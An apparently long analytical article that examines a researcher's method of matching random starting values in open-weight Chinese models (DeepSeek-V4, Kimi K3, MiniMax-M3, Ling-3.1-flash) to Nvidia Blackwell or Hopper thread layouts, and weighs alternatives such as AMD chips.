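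DePue had a suitable chip, a GB200, which he used to test Kimi K3. That test indirectly supports the Pro result by confirming that a GB200 produces the 152-SM layout, but it does not confirm the seed DePue found for Pro or that a GB200 using that seed would produce Pro's starting values.

A direct test of Pro may well be possible. The two V4 models share a vocabulary, and DeepSeek trained them with largely the same settings on similar amounts of text. Most tokens that never appeared in Flash's training probably never appeared in Pro's either, so Pro should also have hundreds of untouched rows. DePue may have looked for them and found that they had not survived, or he may have thought the statistical match was enough.

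The strong evidence that "DeepSeek V4" started on Blackwell is therefore mainly about Flash, while Pro is the flagship. Pro has nearly four times as many active parameters as Flash, and DeepSeek trained it on slightly more text, so training it took about four times as much computing. If the Pro match turned out to be wrong, DePue would still have shown that DeepSeek had access to a Blackwell chip, but he would have lost his evidence about the flagship.

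### Why the two models might match different chips

In a token table the width of Flash's, the layouts for 148 and 152 agree only on the first 74 rows, so the small difference between the numbers is not measurement error. If a GB200 had filled Flash's table, a B300 would have failed DePue's test, as the H100 did.

The difference between the two models also makes a software fault a less likely explanation. DeepSeek trained both with the same framework, so a fault that produced a Blackwell-like layout would probably have given both models the same thread count. The framework also builds on the one DeepSeek used for V3, and V3 matches Hopper.

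DeepSeek therefore probably had access to two kinds of Blackwell system. Nvidia usually sells the B200 and B300 in servers with eight graphics chips, and the GB200 and GB300 in racks where fast connections link 72 of them. Flash matches the servers and Pro matches the racks, but any explanation for this difference is conjecture.

Pro's size is one possible reason it would get the racks. It has more than five times as many weights as Flash, so DeepSeek had to spread it across more chips, and chips that hold different experts constantly exchange data. The racks' faster connections would help with this. But by DeepSeek's own formula, Flash needs faster connections than Pro for the same amount of computing. Each gigabyte per second of connection speed is enough to keep up with about 6.1 trillion calculations per second in Pro, but only about 4.1 trillion in Flash, because Flash's experts are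 smaller. Connection speed alone therefore does not explain why Pro would get the racks, although Pro's total size still might.

A simpler possibility is that DeepSeek used whatever chips were available. It may have trained the two models at the same time on separate clusters, or started one of them before it had access to the second kind of system.

The difference might also apply only to initialization. DeepSeek describes a scheduler that can interrupt any task on its cluster to free chips for more urgent work. If the cluster contained several types of chip, the short job of creating the starting weights could have run on whichever machines were free, and DeepSeek could then have trained the model on other chips.

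### DeepSeek's move from Hopper to Blackwell

The Hopper match for DeepSeek-V3, a December 2024 model, agrees with what the company disclosed. *DeepSeek Snubs Nvidia for Huawei* reports that the chairman of the US House committee on China said in January that Nvidia gave DeepSeek extensive technical help with training the model.

V4 came out sixteen months after V3, and the fingerprints cannot show when in that time DeepSeek first used Blackwell. The models it released in between, such as R1 and V3.2, build on V3's weights, so they inherit V3's starting values and therefore its Hopper fingerprint, regardless of which chips DeepSeek used for the additional training.

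The timeline before V4's release in April suggests that DeepSeek created Flash's starting weights around the beginning of 2026 or earlier. DePue assumes that training took six to eight weeks. Post-training must have taken additional time, because DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models and combined their abilities in a single model. Huawei also had V4 for several weeks before the release. The estimated date fits The Information's December 2025 report that DeepSeek was using Blackwell chips, but it is too rough to confirm the report.

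DeepSeek had replaced both V4 models by the time DePue published his findings. On 10 September 2026, DeepSeek (2026) announced V4.1-Flash and retired V4-Flash. It also said requests for V4-Pro would go to V4.1-Flash from 14 September.

DePue's table of models from the four companies does not include V4.1-Flash, which would be a good next test of his method. The model has 552 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as V4-Flash, and a new architecture, so DeepSeek probably created most of its starting weights from scratch. A Blackwell match would then be new evidence about DeepSeek's chips, not a match inherited from V4. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the model's technical paper, introduces a new way of updating the token table, which may make the starting values harder to recover.

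DeepSeek has also continued to work with Huawei. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) reports that DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its programming tools on 30 September. It later released the code it uses to run V4.1-Flash on Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). This is inference code, so it doesn't show which chips DeepSeek used to train the model.

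Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2028, possibly by 2027. If DeepSeek also starts to initialize its models on Ascend chips, searching those models for Nvidia thread layouts will probably turn up nothing.

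## What was found in Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1-Pro?

DePue matched both Kimi models to a chip with 152 SMs, which means a GB200 or GB300. For K3, he also ran a test on a physical GB200, which reproduced all 13 rows of weights that had kept their starting values. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that develops both models, says K3.1-Pro is K3 with more post-training. The K3.1-Pro match therefore comes from the same starting weights and is not a separate finding.

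Moonshot AI announced K3 in mid-July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. Its announcement, *Kimi K3*, gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters and calls it the first open model in the 3-trillion class. K3 accepts text and images, up to a million tokens at once. Like DeepSeek's V4 models, it is a mixture of experts, and each token passes through 16 of its 896 experts. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, by codepointer, puts the number of parameters active for each token at 104 billion, about twice as many as in DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

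K3 was easily the strongest open-weight model at its release. It ranked fourth of 580 models on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, codepointer reports. When Moonshot announced K3.1-Pro on 23 October, only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher on the same index, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Moonshot put the weights online in early November, so DePue had only about a week to examine them before he published.

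### What Moonshot has disclosed about its chips

Moonshot named the H800 as the chip for Kimi K2 and K2.5, but DePue lists no such disclosure for K3 or K3.1-Pro. When K3 launched, Moonshot had not described the model's training data or methods either, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Moonshot later released a technical report with the weights, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*.

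The K3 announcement names two Nvidia chips, but only in examples of what the model can do. In one test, Moonshot had K3 and several competing models speed up pieces of graphics-chip code on an H200 and on a chip from "an alternative vendor". In another, K3 wrote a compiler, which translates code into instructions for a chip. Moonshot measured the results on an L20, a card Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

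James (2026), in *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5*, inferred from disclosures like these that Moonshot was working with export-grade Nvidia chips and chips from an unnamed second supplier. That was a reasonable guess in July, before anyone outside the company could examine the weights. But the announcement shows only which chips Moonshot had available for testing code. Moonshot did not say there that it trained K3 on the H200, so DePue's result does not contradict the announcement.

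Two other details in the announcement are consistent with Blackwell. K3 uses the MXFP4 and MXFP8 number formats, which suit Blackwell for the same reason as the FP4 in DeepSeek's V4 models. Moonshot also recommends running the model on systems that join at least 64 chips with fast connections, and Nvidia's GB200 racks join 72 Blackwell chips.

Neither detail is strong evidence about training. Moonshot says it chose the number formats for "broad hardware compatibility", and it began preparing the model for them only in post-training. The advice about 64 chips is for running the finished model, and companies other than Nvidia also sell systems of that size.

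### Thirteen rows on a GB200

DePue's search had already found a seed for K3 and a match at 152 SMs. He then used the seed to regenerate the starting values on a GB200. Antipov reports that all 13 surviving rows matched those in the published model.

K3 had only 13 matching rows, compared with the 461 that a B300 reproduced for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but each row contains thousands of weights, and every weight is a separate comparison. If K3's rows have 7,168 weights, the same as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, one perfectly matching row gives about 85 sigma. Thirteen such rows contain about 93,000 weights and give about 305 sigma. With 4,096 weights per row, the total would still be about 230 sigma.

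DePue could have found some matches by luck, because he could choose among 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout and among all the rows in the model. But if K3's token table had 160,000 rows and he had compared each one with every combination, the best match expected by luck would have a correlation of only about 0.1, while a row that a chip has reproduced has a correlation close to 1. DePue also could not pick a different seed for each of the 13 rows, because one seed had to account for all of them.

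The test also requires rows far enough down the token table for the layouts to differ. The example below follows the first weight in row 100,000, counting from zero, of a table with 7,168 weights per row, assuming one chip fills the table from the top.

| Layout | Thread that fills the weight | Pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 132 SMs (Hopper) | 139,264 | 2,652 |
| 148 SMs (B200 or B300) | 262,144 | 2,365 |
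| 152 SMs (GB200 or GB300) | 196,608 | 2,303 |

The threads that follow generate the rest of the row on the same pass, so the three chips fill it with unrelated sets of numbers even from the same seed. If a GB200 reproduces the row, the other two layouts can't. Another 12 rows would add little evidence, so DePue needed only one well-preserved row in a useful position.

So few rows may have survived in K3 because Moonshot reserved fewer spare tokens in its vocabulary or used more of them in post-training. This is conjecture, but it would explain the gap between K3 and V4-Flash without casting doubt on either test.

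### How this differs from a statistical match

A match from the search alone, such as the one for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, can come from a weak correlation across a very large number of weights. With a correlation of 0.01, for example, a match would need about 930 million weights to reach the 305 sigma that 13 perfect rows can give.

The two results would have the same sigma, but the one from the 13 rows would be easier to trust. The sigma of a faint correlation depends heavily on DePue's estimate of the random variation, but that estimate hardly matters when the match is near-perfect. Anyone can compare a published row with a generated one and see that the numbers agree.

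DePue could have calculated the 13 rows on an ordinary computer, but he would have had to assume that a GB200 divides the work as PyTorch's code implies. Running the job on a GB200 let him observe how the chip divides it.

The K3 test still has gaps. For V4-Flash, Antipov gives a count of bit-for-bit matches and mentions an H100 that failed to reproduce the rows, but does neither for K3. The missing H100 comparison matters less, because the arithmetic shows that an H100 would fail on any row far down the table. A GB300 has the same number of SMs as the GB200 and would presumably do as well. DePue also has not ruled out the AMD alternative for K3.

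The 13 rows also contain only about one in 30 million of K3's weights. Concluding that Blackwell chips created the whole model means assuming that Moonshot created the other weights in the same way. Companies normally do use a single program to fill all the tensors in one job. But the assumption can fail, because an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.7-Code, contains weights from two generations of chip.

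### K3.1-Pro starts from K3

DePue found the same seed in K3.1-Pro as in K3 and wrote that the newer model "may be" K3 with further post-training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* had already described K3.1-Pro as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3" and said the company used far more computing power for post-training this time.

The shared seed alone could not show whether Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1-Pro were trained separately, because engineers often reuse seeds. Two models with the same design, seed and type of chip begin with identical weights even if the company then trains them separately. Moonshot said it trained one model from scratch and then developed it further, which rules out separate training.

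The six models therefore represent five initializations. Two match 148 SMs (DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3) and three match 152 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3 and Ling-3.1-flash). DePue's estimates of the number of chips also cover five training runs, leaving out K3.1-Pro. He correctly counts six published models with a Blackwell match, but five is the right number for judging how likely the overall finding is to be wrong, because an unknown error that produced the match in K3 would almost certainly have produced the one in K3.1-Pro.

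K3.1-Pro is still a useful check on the method. If DePue searched its weights from scratch and found K3's seed again, his search gives repeatable results. If he only tried K3's seed on the new weights, the match at least shows that the trace survived a lot of further training. Either way, the method correctly linked two models that Moonshot says are related.

The match doesn't show which chips Moonshot used to turn K3 into K3.1-Pro. Moonshot used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. The company says it did this across hundreds of fields. K3.1-Pro would have kept K3's starting values whether Moonshot used Blackwell chips, Hopper chips or another maker's. The model's November release is therefore not evidence that Moonshot was still using Blackwell chips in the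 autumn.

### Dating Moonshot's move from Hopper

K3.1-Pro inherited its weights from an earlier model, as have other Kimi releases, so the fingerprints in a Kimi model may come from one of its predecessors.

| Model | Released | Source of the main weights | Matching chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | New | Hopper |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Kimi K2 | Hopper |
| Kimi K2.7-Code | June 2026 | Hopper-era weights | Hopper, with a small part matching B200 or B300 |
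| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | New | GB200 or GB300 |
| Kimi K3.1-Pro | November 2026 | Kimi K3 | GB200 or GB300 |

Kimi K2 has 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025). Moonshot made K2.5 by training K2's base version on another 15 trillion tokens of text and other material such as images (SiliconANGLE, 2026). K2.5 therefore had about twice as much training as K2, but most of its parameters still had the starting values Moonshot had generated for K2.

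This weakens one of DePue's dates. He writes that Moonshot's models match Hopper through K2.5, in January 2026, which suggests that the company was still using Hopper chips around then. But the fingerprint in K2.5's main weights goes back to the creation of K2, in July 2025 at the latest, so K2.5 would match Hopper even if Moonshot had done all the additional training on Blackwell. Moonshot's own statement about the H800 is better evidence that it used Hopper for K2.5.

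Moonshot probably created K3's starting weights by May 2026, since DePue assumes that training took at least two months and the company announced the model in mid-July. Judging by the fingerprints alone, Moonshot could have moved to Blackwell at any time between the creation of K2 and that spring. The H800 disclosure narrows this period if it covers all of K2.5's additional training.

K3 itself is unlikely to have inherited much from the K2 models. It has almost three times as many parameters, more than twice as many experts, and a different mechanism for relating the tokens in a text to one another. Moonshot could have copied some compatible parts, such as rows of the token table. But copied rows would have kept their Hopper layout, and the 13 rows DePue tested match a GB200.

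### Two generations of chip in K2.7-Code

Moonshot posted Kimi K2.7-Code, a version of the K2 line for programming, about six weeks before K3. According to Unemployment Labs, most of the readable pattern in the model matches Hopper, as expected from its ancestry, but a small part matches a chip with 148 SMs.

DePue does not identify the part in his main findings. SemiAnalysis notes from Moonshot's model cards that K2.5, K2.6 and K2.7-Code all have the same architecture, so Moonshot probably replaced an existing component, or reset it to random values and retrained it, rather than adding a new one.

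The vision encoder, which converts images into a form the rest of the model can process, is one candidate. It has about 400 million parameters, or 0.04 percent of the total, and a company can train a new one separately and attach it. Moonshot also published the encoder in a more precise number format than most of the model. Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.7 Code BF16* explains that the company compressed most of the experts to four bits per weight but left the vision encoder, the token table and the attention layers at 16 bits. Exact starting values would be easier to recognise in those parts.

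A few rows for newly added tokens are a less likely explanation, because the layouts for 148 and 152 SMs are identical for the first 303,104 values, or about 42 rows of 7,168 weights. If Moonshot had generated only a handful of new rows, with nothing large before them in the same job, DePue could not have told a B200 from a GB200, or even from a Hopper chip. Unless the part came after a larger tensor in the same job, it must therefore be much larger than a few rows, though still small compared with a trillion weights. The vision encoder would fit, as would a single large tensor elsewhere in the model.

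In K2.7-Code, DePue got a Hopper result for most of the model and a Blackwell result for a small part, from the same download. This mixed result helps check for one kind of error in his method. If something in the way he reads a file made recent models look like Blackwell models, it should affect the whole file.

But it doesn't rule out an error that arose when Moonshot created the weights. The Hopper part dates from 2025 and the other part is presumably newer, so Moonshot may have used different software for each. If a change in that software had produced a misleading layout, only the newer part would show it. The direct test of K3 is stronger evidence against such an error, because a real GB200 running PyTorch reproduced the rows. Anyone proposing a software fault would also have to explain why Moonshot's weights match 148 SMs in one model and 152 in another released a few weeks later.

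DePue does not give a separate sigma value for K2.7-Code in his main findings or count it among the six Blackwell models. He is right to leave it out, because nearly all of its weights come from training on Hopper chips, and listing it would probably lead readers to think that Moonshot had trained the whole model on Blackwell.

K2.7-Code also shows why a fingerprint is uncertain evidence of which chips trained a model. If Moonshot ran the last stage of the model's training on Hopper chips, the fingerprint in the Blackwell part points to the wrong generation for that stage. If it used Blackwell chips, the fingerprint in most of the model is the wrong one. Both fingerprints would be right only if the cluster contained both kinds of chip. A model's starting chips and its final training chips can therefore differ in practice. K3's main training could still have taken place on Blackwell, since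 a company has more reason to switch chips when it updates an old model than midway through training a new one.

### A second kind of Blackwell system

Moonshot may already have been training K3 on GB200 or GB300 racks when it used a B200 or B300 for a small part of K2.7-Code. It had probably started K3 before it posted K2.7-Code in June, and the Blackwell part of K2.7-Code could have come before or after that start. The release dates suggest, but don't establish, that Moonshot moved to Blackwell gradually, first for part of K2.7-Code and then for all of K3.

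The two models suggest that Moonshot, like DeepSeek, had access to both kinds of Blackwell system by the summer of 2026. Both could have been in a single data centre, or they could have come from different sources. The second possibility would fit the US government's allegation that Moonshot bought Blackwell systems and also rented time on foreign ones. For K2.7-Code, brief access to one 148-SM chip would have been enough to create the part that DePue found.

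## What was found in MiniMax-M3 and Ling-3.1-flash?

DePue matched MiniMax-M3 to a chip with 148 SMs (a B200 or B300) and Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash to one with 152 (a GB200 or GB300). Unemployment Labs reports tests on physical chips only for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, so the MiniMax and Ling identifications rest on the statistical match.

The M3 match is DePue's only evidence that MiniMax used Blackwell, and the Ling-3.1-flash match is his only evidence that Ant Group did. DeepSeek has two models with Blackwell matches, and Moonshot has K3 and part of K2.7-Code. The earlier allegations he cites concern only DeepSeek and Moonshot.

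| | MiniMax-M3 | Ling-3.1-flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights published | 7 June 2026 | 15 October 2026 |
| Total parameters | 428 billion | 560 billion |
| Active parameters | 23 billion | 25 billion |
| Matching layout | 148 SMs (B200 or B300) | 152 SMs (GB200 or GB300) |
| Previous model, matching Hopper | MiniMax-M2.7 | Ling-3.0-flash |
| Active parameters of previous model | About 10 billion | 5.1 billion |

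### MiniMax-M3

MiniMax is an AI company based in Shanghai. Its M3 is a mixture-of-experts model that accepts text, images and video, up to a million tokens at once. In its model card, MiniMax lists 428 billion total parameters, of which 23 billion are active. NVIDIA (2026), in its own card for the model, lists about 22 billion active parameters and dates the Hugging Face release to 7 June.

MiniMax's model card does not give the number of tokens used to train M3. Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, puts it at more than 100 trillion, three times as many as for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DePue must have assumed far fewer, because by his own formula his estimate of 500 to 600 chips corresponds to roughly 10 to 25 trillion tokens. The token count affects the size of the training run, but not the identification of the chip that created the weights. Longer training would make the starting values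 harder to find, but it could not change one thread layout into another.

The card does not name the training hardware either. Nvidia's card mentions "faster training" on its hardware, but Nvidia uses this standard wording on its cards for many models, and it does not show how MiniMax trained M3. MiniMax was more open about an earlier model, MiniMax-M1. In its June 2025 report on that model, it said that the reinforcement learning had taken three weeks on 512 H800 chips.

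### From M2.7 to M3

MiniMax-M2.7, from April 2026, matches Hopper. MiniMax could have changed chips months before the spring of 2026, although the release dates of M2.7 and M3 suggest a change that spring. M2.7 is the latest in a line that began with M2 in October 2025 and continued with M2.1 and M2.5. If MiniMax made the later versions by training M2 further, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2, then M2.7's fingerprint dates from the creation of M2 and doesn't show which chips MiniMax was using in 2026.

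MiniMax had probably also started M3 before or around the time it released M2.7. DePue assumes that M3's training took two to three months, which would mean MiniMax initialized it by early April. MiniMax could therefore have initialized its first Blackwell model at any time between the creation of M2 and early April.

M3 is almost certainly not a continuation of M2.7. MiniMax writes that M3 was trained on mixed modalities (text, images and video together) "from the very first step". Taken literally, this rules out starting from M2.7, which MiniMax had trained on text. M3 also has more than twice as many active parameters and a different attention mechanism, the part of a model that relates the tokens in a text to one another. According to Kili Technology, the M2 models compared each token with all the earlier ones. M3 mostly compares each token with a selection of the earlier ones, a mechanism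 that MiniMax presented as new when it announced the model.

Testing M3.1 Flash, a newer version of M3, could show whether DePue's result is repeatable. MiniMax published its weights on 23 October, and it has the same total and active parameter counts as M3, according to 凤凰网科技's *MiniMax开源M3.1 Flash* (2026). The matching counts suggest that MiniMax developed it from M3's weights. If so, a search should find M3's seed and the 148-SM layout again. That would support DePue's reading of M3, but it would not be evidence of a second initialization on Blackwell.

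On its first day, M3.1 Flash ran on chips from Nvidia, AMD, Huawei, Alibaba's T-Head, Moore Threads and several other Chinese makers, but this was inference, not training. MiniMax also moved most of the experts to four-bit calculations to make inference more efficient.

### Ling-3.1-flash

Ant Group, the Hangzhou company behind the payment service Alipay, publishes its open models under the name inclusionAI. It launched Ling-3.1-flash with a two-week free trial and planned to release the weights afterwards, according to TechNode's *Ant Group launches Ling-3.1-flash with 560 billion parameters* (2026), published on 30 September. It released them on 15 October, according to 凤凰网科技's *蚂蚁百灵开源Ling-3.1-flash* (2026).

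DePue's table dates Ling-3.1-flash to October, when the weights came out, but Ant Group had finished training it by the end of September. If training took two to three months, the company created the starting weights by the end of July at the latest, or earlier if post-training took more time. DePue lists no hardware disclosure for Ling-3.1-flash or Ling-3.0-flash.

The October article mentions Hopper chips only for running the model. Ant Group compressed the weights from about 534 gigabytes to 292, which cut the number of Hopper chips needed in its test from eight to four. It may have chosen Hopper chips for the test because many of its potential users have them.

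### Two fingerprints in about two months

Ant Group (2026) announced Ling-3.0-flash on 27 July, about nine weeks before it launched Ling-3.1-flash. DePue dates Ling-3.0-flash to August, and matches it to Hopper and Ling-3.1-flash to Blackwell. Further training would not have changed the match, so Ant Group must have created new starting values for at least the part of Ling-3.1-flash in which DePue found the Blackwell match.

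Ling-3.1-flash's size also suggests a new initialization, since it has more than four times as many parameters as Ling-3.0-flash, which has 124 billion. Ant Group made *Ling-3.0-flash-Fin* by continuing to train Ling-3.0-flash on finance, and kept the same 124 billion total and 5.1 billion active parameters. The finance model should therefore still match Hopper, whichever chips Ant Group used for the additional training.

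inclusionAI's model card, *Ling-3.1-flash*, says the new model "builds upon Ling-3.0-flash" with architectural improvements. Ant Group may have reused the design, software or training data. It may also have reused some of the weights, because developers can enlarge a mixture-of-experts model by copying its experts and training the copies further. Copied experts would probably retain traces of the Hopper layout. DePue reports a mixture of Hopper and Blackwell patterns for Kimi K2.7-Code but not for Ling-3.1-flash, so Ant Group probably created most of the larger model from scratch.

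The dates make it quite likely that Ant Group had Blackwell and Hopper chips at the same time. It must have created Ling-3.1-flash on Blackwell by about the time it announced Ling-3.0-flash, and perhaps a month earlier, and it was still running tests on Hopper in the autumn. The company may have had two clusters, or one cluster with both kinds of chip, and it could have rented either.

This does not show that Ant Group was training one model on Hopper while training the other on Blackwell, because it may have finished the main training of Ling-3.0-flash well before the announcement. Using both kinds of chip at once would make sense, though. Ling-3.0-flash needs only about a fifth as much computing per training token as its successor, so an older or smaller cluster could have been enough.

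On 5 November, Ant Group released Ling-3.2-flash, which adds images and video, according to TechNode's *Ant launches Ling-3.2-flash multimodal model with million-token context* (2026). It also has 560 billion parameters and came out only five weeks after Ling-3.1-flash. Ant Group therefore probably developed it from the same weights, so a Blackwell match in Ling-3.2-flash would most likely be inherited from Ling-3.1-flash.

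### Ant Group and Chinese chips

Ant Group's best-known work on cheaper chips predates both models by more than a year. In March 2025, its Ling team published *Every FLOP Counts*, a paper on training a model with about 300 billion parameters without "premium" graphics chips. The team reported that lower-specification hardware cut computing costs by about 20 percent, but did not name the chips.

Bloomberg reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that Ant Group had used Chinese chips, including ones from Alibaba and Huawei. According to Bloomberg, the company still used Nvidia chips but relied mostly on alternatives, including AMD and Chinese chips, for its latest models.

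Neither the paper nor Bloomberg's article contradicts DePue's findings, because both describe models from 2025. The Hopper match for Ling-3.0-flash suggests that Ant Group was again creating at least some of its models on Nvidia chips by mid-2026.

Ant Group has experience training on several makers' chips, so it is less certain that the chip used to initialize Ling-3.1-flash also trained it than it would be for a company that uses only Nvidia hardware. Ant Group could have created the starting weights on a GB200 and done some of the training on Chinese chips. Its reported use of AMD chips also makes the AMD alternative more relevant to Ling-3.1-flash than to the other models.

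### How strong the matches are without a physical test

The strongest evidence for M3 and for Ling-3.1-flash is at least 49 sigma in each case, while chance could produce about 8. DePue does not give a separate sigma value for either model in his main findings. If the random variation follows a bell curve, the probability that his search would find even one 49-sigma match by luck is less than one in 10^500. An error in the code or the assumptions is vastly more likely, so luck is not a serious explanation for either match.

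The test on held-out weights that Owen describes can use a lower significance threshold than the search, because it checks only one combination. In a single test, a 5 sigma result would occur by chance about once in 3.5 million attempts, and DePue's weakest reported test reaches 20 sigma.

A strong match can identify the thread layout as well as the seed. Suppose the correct seed and a 148-SM layout give a match of 49 sigma, spread evenly over a tensor with a billion weights. With the same seed and a Hopper layout, only the first 270,336 values would be in the right place, and the expected score would fall to about 0.01 sigma. The 152-SM Blackwell layout would score hardly any better. If DePue compared enough weights beyond the point where the layouts start to give different values, he could therefore distinguish Blackwell from Hopper, and one Blackwell layout from the other, without running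 anything on a chip.

The published format of Ling-3.1-flash should not have weakened the match much. At 534 gigabytes, the model takes up about one byte per weight, so Ant Group must have stored most of the weights as eight-bit numbers. Rounding to eight bits typically changes a weight by 2 or 3 percent. That prevents a bit-for-bit comparison but barely affects a statistical search, because the rounded weights would still have a correlation above 0.999 with the originals.

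The physical tests on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3 give some indirect support to the Blackwell readings for M3 and Ling-3.1-flash, because they show that the search can correctly recover both Blackwell layouts from the weights of a fully trained model. But MiniMax and Ant Group each have their own training software, so if either company creates starting values in an unusual way, tests on DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models might not reveal it.

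A direct test would be fairly simple if each model has at least one well-preserved row far enough down its token table. DePue or another researcher could run the recovered seed on a B300 for M3 and a GB200 for Ling-3.1-flash, then compare the results with the published weights. Both companies' files are public, so the test would not need their cooperation.

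## Could something other than Blackwell explain the matches?

An AMD chip, the MI300X, could in principle explain the matches for five of the six models. It produces the same thread layouts as Blackwell when its operator restricts it to about half of its processing units. DePue has ruled out this explanation for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and considers it very unlikely for the other five models. He has identified no other alternative to Blackwell.

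Chance is very unlikely to explain the matches, because the best match for every model is at least 49 sigma and chance could produce only about 8. Anyone proposing another explanation has to identify what else could have filled in the weights with exactly 303,104 or 311,296 threads.

### An AMD chip at half size

The MI300X has eight compute dies (separate pieces of silicon), each with 38 compute units, according to Chips and Cheese's *Testing AMD's Giant MI300X* (2024). Compute units are AMD's counterpart to SMs, and the chip has 304 in total. With 2,048 threads per unit, it would use 622,592 threads, twice as many as a GB200, and its layout would match none of the six models.

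According to Owen, DePue confirmed that an AMD MI300X set to use 148 or 152 of its compute units reproduces the two Blackwell layouts. Philox generates the same sequence for each thread on AMD and Nvidia chips, so the random numbers land in the same positions when the thread counts are equal.

The 152-unit setting is easier to explain than the 148-unit one. The MI300X has 304 units, so a company that split each chip into two equal devices would get four complete dies and 152 units on each. Both devices would produce the GB200 layout, and no part of the chip would be idle. Nothing in the chip's design leads to 148. An operator could reach 148 by using four dies and switching off one unit on each, but for no obvious benefit. The AMD explanation is therefore harder to believe for MiniMax-M3 than for the four models that match 152.

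AMD chips can train models of this general kind. AMD's *Introducing Instella-MoE* presents a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that the company trained from scratch on its MI300X and MI325X chips. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is about 18 times as large. AMD has also published a guide to training V4-Flash's architecture on a newer chip, the MI355X. Standard training code needed changes first because of the model's unusual design, which mixes three types of attention. The guide came out after V4, so it isn't evidence about which chips DeepSeek used, but it weakens the argument that only Nvidia chips could have trained such a model.

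### Telling the makers apart by the last digits

Philox generates whole numbers using arithmetic that is exact on any chip. Turning those numbers into starting values takes functions such as logarithms and cosines, which a chip can only approximate. Nvidia and AMD chips approximate them slightly differently, so the same whole number can produce results that differ in the last digits. DePue used the differences in one such calculation to tell Nvidia chips from AMD chips.

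Most of these differences disappear when a company stores the weights. The chip calculates with about seven significant digits, but a common 16-bit storage format keeps only two or three. A tiny difference survives only if the two results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. For example, 0.01234999 and 0.01235001 are almost equal but round to 0.0123 and 0.0124 at three significant digits.

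DePue compared 377 values in V4-Flash for which Nvidia's and AMD's results differ. The published weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 cases and AMD's in none, according to Owen. If an AMD chip had created the weights, AMD's results should have matched. If the values contained no information about the maker and each match were equally likely to go either way, getting all 363 matches for Nvidia would be as unlikely as tossing 363 heads in a row.

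The other 14 values match neither maker, probably because training changed them slightly. A third kind of chip is an unlikely explanation, because it would have had to match Nvidia on all of the other 363.

The B300 test supports this explanation if the 377 values come from the 469 rows that DePue tried to reproduce. The B300 matched 445 of those rows bit for bit, so the 14 mismatched values must all be in the other 24. Those 24 rows are about 5 percent of the total and should contain about 19 of the 377 values. If training changed most of the stored numbers in these rows but left some alone, one would expect about 14 mismatches. This is conjecture, because DePue may have taken the values from elsewhere in the model.

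For V4-Flash, the last digits point to an Nvidia chip and the thread layout to one with 148 units. Together they firmly identify the chip as a B200 or B300, the only Nvidia data-centre chips with that many units.

### Why AMD is still possible for five models

The same test was inconclusive for the other five models, probably because it needs starting values that are preserved down to the last stored digit. The search for the thread layout does not require this.

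Kimi K3's inconclusive result suggests that its rows match the GB200's values closely but not bit for bit, and so too loosely for the test to settle the maker. If the 377 values in V4-Flash do come from the 469 rows, about one value in 5,100 distinguishes the makers. At that rate, K3's 13 surviving rows would contain only 10 to 18 such values, depending on the width of the rows. Even ten intact values would give a fairly clear answer, because all ten would match the wrong maker by luck only about once in a thousand attempts.

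The reproduction on a GB200 does not rule out AMD for K3 either. An MI300X restricted to 152 units would have reproduced the 13 rows almost as well, with the same numbers in the same positions and differences only in the last digits.

Ant Group's eight-bit storage format would have removed the necessary digits from most of Ling-3.1-flash's weights. The cause is less clear for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, but training may have left too few exact values.

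DePue still thinks AMD is very unlikely because a company would have had to configure a whole cluster in an unusual way. This is a good argument, because a training program normally creates the starting weights itself, on the same machines and with the same settings it then uses for training. A company that restricted its chips to half their units would probably have trained the model that way too, wasting half its computing power. Splitting each chip in two would avoid the waste but leave engineers with twice as many devices, each with half the memory, which would usually be a disadvantage in training a very large model.

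The companies' earlier models are also evidence that they did not switch to AMD chips. All four companies were using Hopper chips before, and much of their software would have carried over to Blackwell. Chips and Cheese notes that CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, is not compatible with competitors' chips. Moving to AMD would have meant adapting a lot of specialised code.

The strength of the case against AMD varies among the five models:

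- **DeepSeek-V4-Pro:** DeepSeek created V4-Flash on an Nvidia chip and used the same training framework for Pro. The AMD explanation would require the company to have used two makers' chips for two models that it released on the same day.
- **Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro:** The US government's July allegation about Moonshot, which Ferreira reported, does not depend on DePue's method and names the same maker. TechCrunch, which Owen cites, adds that the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had used export-banned Nvidia chips, based on US intelligence sources. On the other side, the unnamed "alternative vendor" whose chip Moonshot used for a coding test could be AMD. One chip for testing code would still be a long way from a training cluster.
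- **MiniMax-M3:** No government allegation or leak about MiniMax has come to light that would help decide between the makers. The best argument against AMD is that 148 would be such an odd setting for an MI300X.
- **Ling-3.1-flash:** This is the model for which AMD is most plausible. Ant Group has reportedly used AMD chips before, and the model matches 152, the more natural setting.

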